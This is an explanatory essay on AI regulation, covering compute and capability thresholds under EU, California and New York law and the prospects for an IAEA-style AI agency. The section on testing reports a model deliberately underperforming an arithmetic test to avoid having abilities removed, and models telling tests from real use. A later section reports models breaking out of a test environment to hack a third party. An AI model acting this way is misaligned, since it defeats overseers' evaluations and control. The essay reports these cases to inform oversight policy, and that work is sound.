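The failure of the Appellate Body applies most directly to AI governance, because it had little to do with tariffs. If every member must approve a regulator's inspectors, the country with the most to hide can block appointments and keep the posts empty. A treaty could instead let a large majority make appointments, and let a decision stand when nobody is available to hear an appeal. It could also let officials stay until their successors arrive, but the text would have to include that rule. *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019) reports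 that one of the main American complaints was that judges kept hearing appeals after their terms had expired.

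## Can a model's capability level decide who regulates it?

A regulator that oversees only models that have reached a certain capability level needs a way to identify them. The EU, California and New York all start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and treat a high number as a sign of high capability. The amount of training compute at which legal duties begin is called a compute threshold.

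### Counting the arithmetic

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for large models of the standard design:

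training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). Training would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. The model would give the developer extra duties in the EU but none under either state law.

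A developer can check the figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. This model would need about 52 days on 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and averaging 40% of that speed. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. An error that large would put the true figure between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

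Design choices can affect the compute estimate more than measurement error does. Many models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the rule overstates their compute. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters on each token, its count would be 3.6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold.

The law also has to specify which compute counts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded samples, but exclude safety testing and failed experiments. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For the example model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary customisation needs.

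### What the three laws require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Other test | The Commission can add or remove models | Heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents, file a disclosure statement |
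| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act places a model in its regulated class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model above 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept this threshold, as the July text of the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

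The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, even if training has not finished. It can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law can use an imperfect measure here because the developer can contest the result and the Commission can override it.

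New York's law changed more. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that closely follows California's, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

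California had narrowed its own bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the concessions to opponents: legislators dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions. The law instead requires the state's technology department to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after. In November 2026 the governor's office announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

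These thresholds determine whether a model is regulated, but not by whom. California, New York and the EU use nearly the same kind of threshold but chose quite different regulators. In California, the technology department reviews the definitions, a cybersecurity centre receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue. New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. The EU gave the job to the Commission's AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

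### Why the same number comes to mean less

Researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then after two years another developer could match the example model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU would not presume that the new model was highly capable.

Prices give a rough idea of how quickly AI is becoming more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that is much steeper than the average.

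These figures suggest that a compute threshold fixed in 2023, when EU legislators settled on theirs, no longer corresponds to the same level of ability. They do not show that the training compute needed for a given ability fell 13-fold a year, because they are prices for running a model and also reflect chip prices and the seller's profit.

Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. A developer has a strong model answer many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers, so the smaller model gains some of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the compute. Companies do this with their own models, and some use false accounts to do it with competitors' models. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the US government should punish the use of false accounts to distill competitors' models.

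When a smaller model is distilled from a stronger one, the EU guidelines don't count the compute that trained the stronger model towards the smaller one's total. New York's original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, closed this gap by treating any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The amended definition doesn't mention distillation.

The threshold also doesn't count the compute customers use to run a model. Models can now reason at length before answering, and longer reasoning often improves their answers. For the example model, producing one token takes about 8 × 10^11 operations. If a user lets it write a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, the compute used for that question rises a thousandfold, but the training total doesn't change.

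Tools and better instructions have a similar effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examined several such additions and found that most improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. An improvement of that size would make the example model perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold in California and New York.

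Legislators who want to correct the drift have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. One reason to raise it is that chips are getting cheaper, so more and more unremarkable models cross a fixed threshold. But better training methods also let developers below the threshold build models with the same abilities, which is a reason to lower it. The threshold should rise with the leading models if the law is meant to cover only those, and fall if the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone make a pathogen, in which case it would eventually apply to a great many developers.

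### Measuring ability directly

Instead of relying on a stand-in for capability, a government could test models and set the threshold on the results. The simplest version would use a single score, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A plain average would be misleading because different models take different tests and old tests become too easy. The index instead estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit the results. A model that does well on hard tests therefore gets a high score even if nobody gave it the easy ones.

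Although a single score is easy to write into a law, it is hard to link to a specific danger. A model could gain several points by improving at mathematics without becoming any more useful to a terrorist, or become much better at virology while its overall score hardly changed. The top score had also been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI reported in September 2026. At that rate, new models would reach a threshold set seven points above the top score in about six months.

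Developers set their own thresholds for each kind of danger. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a person with basic training create a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, one way to qualify was to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. In AI research, the model had to be as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant.

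These thresholds describe what a model could do to the world, which a general score doesn't. Adding them together would repeat the Kyoto Protocol's mistake with its six greenhouse gases.

New York's law combines compute with capability thresholds. Compute and revenue determine which companies it covers most fully, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* requires each of those companies to define and publish its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state specifies the dangers in *Section 1420*, which limits "catastrophic risk" to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

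A capability regime is therefore likely to divide by issue internally. Testing a model's knowledge of pathogens requires biologists, and some of the relevant information is secret. Testing its hacking ability requires security specialists with realistic networks to attack. A single agency would probably have a department for each, and those departments could disagree about the same model much as separate agencies would.

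The agency would still have some advantages over separate bodies. It could get access to the model once and share it among its departments. One official could also decide what to do when the biologists approve a model and the security specialists don't. That decision has to cover the whole model because the same parameters hold both abilities. Although a developer can block hacking requests while allowing biology ones, it can't release the parameters with only the biology ability.

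### What a test can miss

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The testers may have used poor instructions, given the model too little time or left out a tool that a determined user would add. If a model fails a hacking test in March and passes it in June because someone found a better way to prompt it, the model was already over the threshold in March. Regulators can require testers to try harder, but no amount of effort guarantees that they have found everything a model can do.

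Models can also tell tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at it.

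A model's ability to recognise a test matters if the model then behaves differently. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and let it find a document stating that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The researchers built the situation to produce this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often it happens. But a capability threshold creates the same kind of situation, since a high score leads to restrictions. Developers have a similar incentive, and a company that wants to stay below the threshold can test less thoroughly.

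The European Commission warns in its guidelines that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first be inconsistent. Inconsistency matters more when a test can lead to a ban than when it leads only to a published report. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main bills before the US Congress would all create a federal testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. If one of them passed, a developer whose release depended on a disputed test would have good reason to challenge it in court, where the government would have to defend its method.

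### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during the company's own cybersecurity tests and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. The Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post.

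The EU's power to demand access began on 2 August, a few weeks too late for the incident. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The AI Act also covers only models on the EU market, and internal use counts only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model used only for a company's own research may therefore be outside the law, however capable it is.

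The state laws cover more of what happens inside the company. New York's *Section 1422*, as published by Public.Law, will require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California also collects such summaries, but both states rely on the developers' own assessments.

New York's duty to report incidents might not cover a repeat of the July incident. Most of the events it lists involve deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the deception doesn't count if it happens in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". A company could argue that a hacking test fits that description, but the state could answer that nobody had designed the test to make the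 model attack a third party.

### Regulating the developer instead

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would place the main duties on companies instead of models, and only on companies above a certain size, measured for example by annual spending on AI research and development.

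Many of the risks depend on how a company works. It has to protect its models from theft, decide which experiments need supervision, and act on warnings from its staff, and none of this is a property of a single model. An entity rule, which regulates the company, would automatically cover unreleased models. It would also apply whether ability came from training, distillation or longer reasoning, since a company has to pay for all of them. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's management and controls as well as its loans.

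California and New York have adopted part of this idea through their revenue tests. New York goes further by requiring large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1428*. But a company counts as a large developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold, so both laws still depend on measuring training compute.

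Revenue is also a poor measure for this purpose. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models. A measure based on spending would cover that start-up, but neither measure would cover a military laboratory or a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use or host other developers' models.

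Entity rules fit the present industry well because a few very large companies build the leading models. They would work less well if those models became cheap enough for hundreds of companies to build. They also raise the question of who regulates again, since a company has a home country and can move or split itself up. New York's revenue test counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which addresses the simplest kind of split.

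### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for keeping compute as a regulatory measure. They argued that regulators should use it as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but should not rely on it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also separates these tasks. Compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk, so it can be used to select models for scrutiny, while capability thresholds can determine when a developer must add safety measures.

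Compute has practical advantages for a legal rule. California's technology department has to prefer definitions that a developer can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out. Developers plan their compute before training starts, and chip records or cloud bills leave evidence of it. They can measure ability only once there is a model to test, by which time a dangerous one already exists. (Checking such evidence between rival states is a harder problem.)

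Machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that the far smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the next year. By the rule of thumb, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much training compute.

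Her evidence is strong against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger, but weaker against one that uses compute only as a filter, because a filter doesn't have to rank models correctly as long as the dangerous ones are above the threshold. Both models in her example were below 10^25 FLOP, so neither would have triggered the EU's presumption. The filter fails when a small model is dangerous in itself, and drift makes that more likely each year.

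The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. If the filter selects a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, the law requires no tests, and the regulator may never learn of the mistake. A filter therefore needs a way to bring in models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models, and a scientific panel can alert it to those that warrant designation.

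California has no equivalent. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. Officials can recommend a new definition each year, but until the legislature passes one, a developer that stays under 10^26 FLOP has no duties under the law, whatever its model can do.

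## Could an agency modelled on the IAEA govern advanced AI?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for a world AI regulator because it sends inspectors into sensitive sites in countries that distrust one another. But its inspectors may enter only certain sites in some countries, and their powers have grown slowly since 1957, mostly after failures.

### From a speech to a system of inspections

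President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN in December 1953, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". The Soviet Union and Britain had by then tested their own nuclear bombs, and Eisenhower wanted to offer countries civilian nuclear technology in exchange for oversight of how they used it. The agency's statute, which took effect in July 1957, gave it the tasks of promoting peaceful nuclear energy and checking that nobody used its help for military purposes.

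At first, inspectors checked only particular reactors and fuel shipments, often because the supplier had made inspection a condition of sale. Their wider authority came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, thirteen years after the agency began. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promised to pursue disarmament but set no date for it. All other members gave up nuclear weapons and agreed to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return they got a right to civilian nuclear technology.

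The checks, called safeguards, resemble a stock audit. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where, then reports every change. Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples, while cameras and seals cover the time between visits. They then look for a shortfall:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, the one-kilogram gap might be due to theft or measurement error.

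The IAEA decides how large a shortfall of nuclear material matters by using the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
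| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

A passage quoted in George Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) traces the uranium figures to the agency's first safeguards glossary, from 1980. People commonly take the 25 kg as enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the environmental group NRDC that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, or roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

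Accounting errors also grow with the size of the plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore relies on cameras, seals and frequent visits at such plants as well as the accounts.

When inspectors find a problem that a government won't explain, the IAEA's director general takes it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can vote that the country has broken its agreement and report it to the Security Council. The agency can withdraw its own assistance, but it cannot impose sanctions or shut a plant. In 2011 the Board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor, and the Council took no action.

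### What inspectors missed, and what they could not stop

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had not visited. The old inspections could confirm that a declaration was correct but were poor at showing whether it was complete.

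In North Korea the inspectors did detect a problem. The government told them in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, about 90 grams, but their samples indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the Board reported the case to the Security Council that April. After years of negotiation, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The next month it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which lets members leave on three months' notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

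IAEA members responded to these two cases with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts but hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. The protocol addresses Iraq's kind of cheating better than North Korea's, since a government can still refuse entry. It is also voluntary, though more than 140 countries had brought it into force by the end of 2024.

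The IAEA's limits are still visible. In September 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said it had had to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. They had done no on-site checks in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

### One agency in a crowded field

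The IAEA does not control the weapons of the five recognised nuclear states. It applies safeguards only at facilities they have volunteered, and NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions for that year covered material in "selected facilities". India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept checks only on specified items. Even a nuclear state's Additional Protocol can be narrow, as in the version the UK government (2018) published, which requires details of uranium mines only if they produce for a country without nuclear weapons.

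Other institutions and treaties cover nuclear exports, tests and arsenals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting countries, agrees on what its members may sell. It was formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A separate organisation in Vienna runs stations that detect nuclear tests, although the treaty banning those tests has never entered into force. The United States and Russia limited their arsenals through bilateral treaties, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026.

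This is a regime complex, and its parts work together fairly well. Under the suppliers' guidelines, for example, members should not sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to a country that is in breach of its IAEA safeguards agreement. A finding by one institution's inspectors therefore has consequences in another, although neither institution is in charge.

The IAEA is therefore a weak precedent for a single AI authority, because its role is narrow and nuclear governance is divided among several bodies. It is a better precedent for rules that apply before harm occurs. In most countries, its safeguards begin when the government has nuclear material, before anyone has built a weapon, much as a compute threshold applies before anyone has misused a model.

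### What have people proposed for AI?

OpenAI's 2023 proposal is still the clearest statement of the analogy. Besides the agency, it suggested that the leading developers might join one government-backed project or agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Companies would first adopt parts of the future agency's rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into law. OpenAI thought tracking compute and energy use could make the plan workable. The proposal did not specify which countries would belong, how they would vote or what would happen to a country that refused an inspection.

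*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, divides the possible functions among four kinds of institution. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what the technology can do and what risks it poses. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards for the most advanced models and might monitor whether countries follow them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire advanced systems and distribute them to societies that lack access. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on technical safety.

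Each institution has its own likely way of failing. Governments could politicise the commission, and the safety project might not get access to the models it needed to study. The collaborative would help only if poorer countries could use what it gave them.

The IAEA plays two of these roles, controlling nuclear technology and spreading it. This helped attract members, because countries that accepted inspections could expect help with power, medicine and farming. But India's test showed the danger of handing out technology before controls are strong. An AI agency that distributed powerful models would run the same risk, and it could not take a model back once a government had copied it.

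The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

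The cluster limit makes sense given the training limit. Sixteen such chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored owner could break the ban only very slowly, unless many owners combined their chips. The drawback is that the training limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and, unlike the EU's, bans training runs above it.

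UN officials have been vaguer. In June 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but the advisory body he set up that year did not recommend one in its final report. In July 2026 he appealed for worldwide controls, allAfrica (2026) reported. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked UN members to create a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Either a new agency or an agreement among existing national regulators could do this.

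Two people who wanted to succeed Guterres disagreed about the nuclear comparison. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, called in September for governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. She warned of a "huge gap" if they didn't, and wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She did not describe an agency in that interview.

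The other was Grossi, who runs the IAEA. PressTV's *Who's who in the race to lead UN* (2026) listed both among seven contenders in late October. In July Grossi had told a Russian news agency that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because nobody could put everything happening in Russia, China and the United States into one bag and pretend to be managing it. But he did want common criteria and some minimum guarantees from the leading companies, and compared this to the way the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. His remarks were less absolute than the headline of RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), which says he opposed global control of AI.

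| Proposal | What triggers oversight | Main powers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Capability, or resources such as compute | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment | Unspecified |
| Governance Organization, 2023 | The most advanced models | Set standards, perhaps monitor compliance | States |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Training compute and size of chip clusters | Ban large training runs, monitor chips and research | A coalition led by the United States and China |
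| Guterres, November 2026 | Unspecified | Safety measures, testing, independent oversight | UN members |

### Chips can be counted, but models can be copied

Inspectors can control nuclear material partly because it is hard to make. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the useful isotope. Plutonium for weapons normally comes from reprocessing spent reactor fuel. Enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel both require large, specialised plants.

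Advanced AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways. A handful of companies make nearly all of them, using lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A large cluster needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could give every chip an identifier and count the chips on each visit, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. They could also compare a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should use, to detect undeclared chips.

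Checking chip counts against electricity use would leave a margin of error, like the one in plutonium accounting. If a site declares 20,000 chips and inspectors can predict its power use to within 5%, the owner could run about 1,000 undeclared chips without inspectors detecting them.

A country needs new plutonium for each bomb, but the same chips can train a permitted model and later a forbidden one, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were. The IAEA's threshold for nuclear material, the significant quantity, also stays useful for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change, whereas a limit on compute would need regular revision as training methods improve. The dispute over the IAEA's figures suggests that an agency can work with an imperfect threshold, but not that it can work with one that keeps changing.

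The analogy fails for a model's weights, its trained parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Stealing plutonium leaves less in the store, but a thief can copy weights and leave the owner's set intact, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. An auditor can check a data centre's security, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that protecting weights requires much higher security than protecting chips from theft, and that this security may be harder to verify.

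A thief would still need hardware to run the model, but ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would be just enough to hold it. That is a small purchase for a company or a criminal group, and an inspector of large data centres would not notice it. An IAEA for AI could therefore hope to control the making of frontier models much better than their use after a leak. It could not keep the weights secure if the developer published them.

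Inspecting AI companies also puts their secrets at risk, which counting fuel rods mostly doesn't do. To check how a company trained a model, inspectors may need access to its data, code and weights, which are the things rivals most want to steal.

### How far could anyone verify an AI agreement?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took a framework from the IAEA and adapted it to computing. They considered only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A government that wants to prove it is following the rules would have to establish four things:

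- Its declared models and their outputs came from the process it described.
- Those models have the properties the rules require, such as acceptable results on a safety test.
- It has accounted for all the computing done in its known data centres.
- It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

The last item is the problem that Iraq exposed. A cheating government would choose whichever of the four was hardest to check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation of each of the first three but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government would build one, and the system would be only 30% reliable.

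Using several independent methods can raise the chance of detecting a hidden site. If three methods each have a 50% chance of detecting it and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Baker and colleagues identified six methods that they considered largely independent.

Six methods could help an agency check how developers use AI chips. One uses security features inside the chips to record what they compute. Another places devices on the cables between chips and compares the traffic with the declared work. A third uses sensors to measure electricity use or similar signals, and trusted computers to repeat part of the declared training and check whether it produces the claimed result. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

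The methods that rely on people need little new technology, and states could begin using them soon. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many employees must know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods could eventually give much stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems. These include showing that a chip contains no secret back door and building trusted computers that neither side could tamper with.

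The table applies these findings to claims an agency might have to check. The confidence ratings are judgements based on the two verification studies and assume that the government lets inspectors in.

| Claim | Main way to check it | Confidence with methods available in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A known data centre holds the declared chips | Identifiers and a count on site | High |
| The chips did only the declared work | Power use, network traffic, repeating part of the work | Low to moderate |
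| A model passed a required safety test | Confirm which model it is, then rerun the test | Moderate, if the developer gives access |
| The country has no large hidden data centre | Intelligence, satellite images, whistleblowers | Uncertain |
| Nobody has copied the weights | Security audits | Low |
| Nobody is running a dangerous model on a few chips | Monitoring built into chips or networks, where it exists | Very low |

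Even perfect checks would show only that a country followed the rule. If the rule limits a model's score on a biology test, and the test misses a dangerous ability, inspectors could correctly certify that a dangerous model complies. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because 8 kg of plutonium is dangerous no matter who holds it.

Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets or concentrate power. Some of the proposed chips could block forbidden work, which would give whoever controlled them a power that IAEA inspectors have never had. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such block.

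### Does the technology spread too easily?

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he called verification practically impossible because advanced projects are secret, AI has a vast number of users, and the same software can serve civilian and military purposes in many different systems.

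His argument is convincing about the use of AI, but an agency wouldn't have to monitor every user. The IAEA concentrates on the few materials that can make a bomb rather than tracking every hospital's radiation source, and an AI agency could concentrate on the few places that can train a frontier model. Baker and colleagues point out that secrecy was an obstacle in arms control too, and much of their work is about how to check a claim without revealing the confidential information behind it.

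The reply gets weaker with time. The example model from the discussion of thresholds would need about 52 days on 20,000 chips. If the compute needed for the same ability halves every year, then after five years the job would take 52 days on only 625 of the same chips, or on even fewer newer ones. That is below the scale Baker and colleagues studied. An agency could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, as MIRI would, but it would have to inspect far more companies and universities.

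A control system based on large data centres would delay the spread of any particular AI ability by some years. Whether the delay justifies the controls depends on how people use the time. Defenders could patch software or stockpile vaccines. The agency would also be able to control the newest models, which may be the most dangerous, for the longest time.

### Would the leading states join?

The United States is the most obvious obstacle. President Trump rejected international governance of AI in September 2026. That same month, he had executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, The Brussels Times reported. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the former UN negotiator Tony Oweke says any UN role beyond hosting discussions depends on convincing Washington, which he calls "an extremely uphill task". Nighat Dad, a former member of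 the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few developers and their home governments can slow AI down.

The IAEA became useful without controlling the leading nuclear powers, but its purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. With AI, much of the danger comes from the countries that are already ahead, because their companies will be the first to build any model that people can't control. An agency that inspected every country except the United States and China would miss the laboratories most likely to build such a model.

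A better precedent for those two countries may be the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, and neither had to trust an international agency. Two rivals can agree on such terms without waiting for 190 other governments, but they can also abandon them. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

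The leading states could also have selfish reasons to accept checks. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to many countries because it can't see how buyers will use them. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how the chips were used, American companies could sell more of them without giving up the security aims of the restrictions. Buyers would accept inspections in exchange for chips, which is close to Eisenhower's original bargain. This would work on countries that need American chips, but less well on China, which makes its own, though fewer and less efficient ones so far.

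Other governments have some influence over American companies even if the United States stays out. Aguirre wants every country to require developers to get a license before they build or release powerful systems, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A large market such as the EU could do this alone. But it couldn't easily regulate a model that a company kept for its own research or sold only to its own government.

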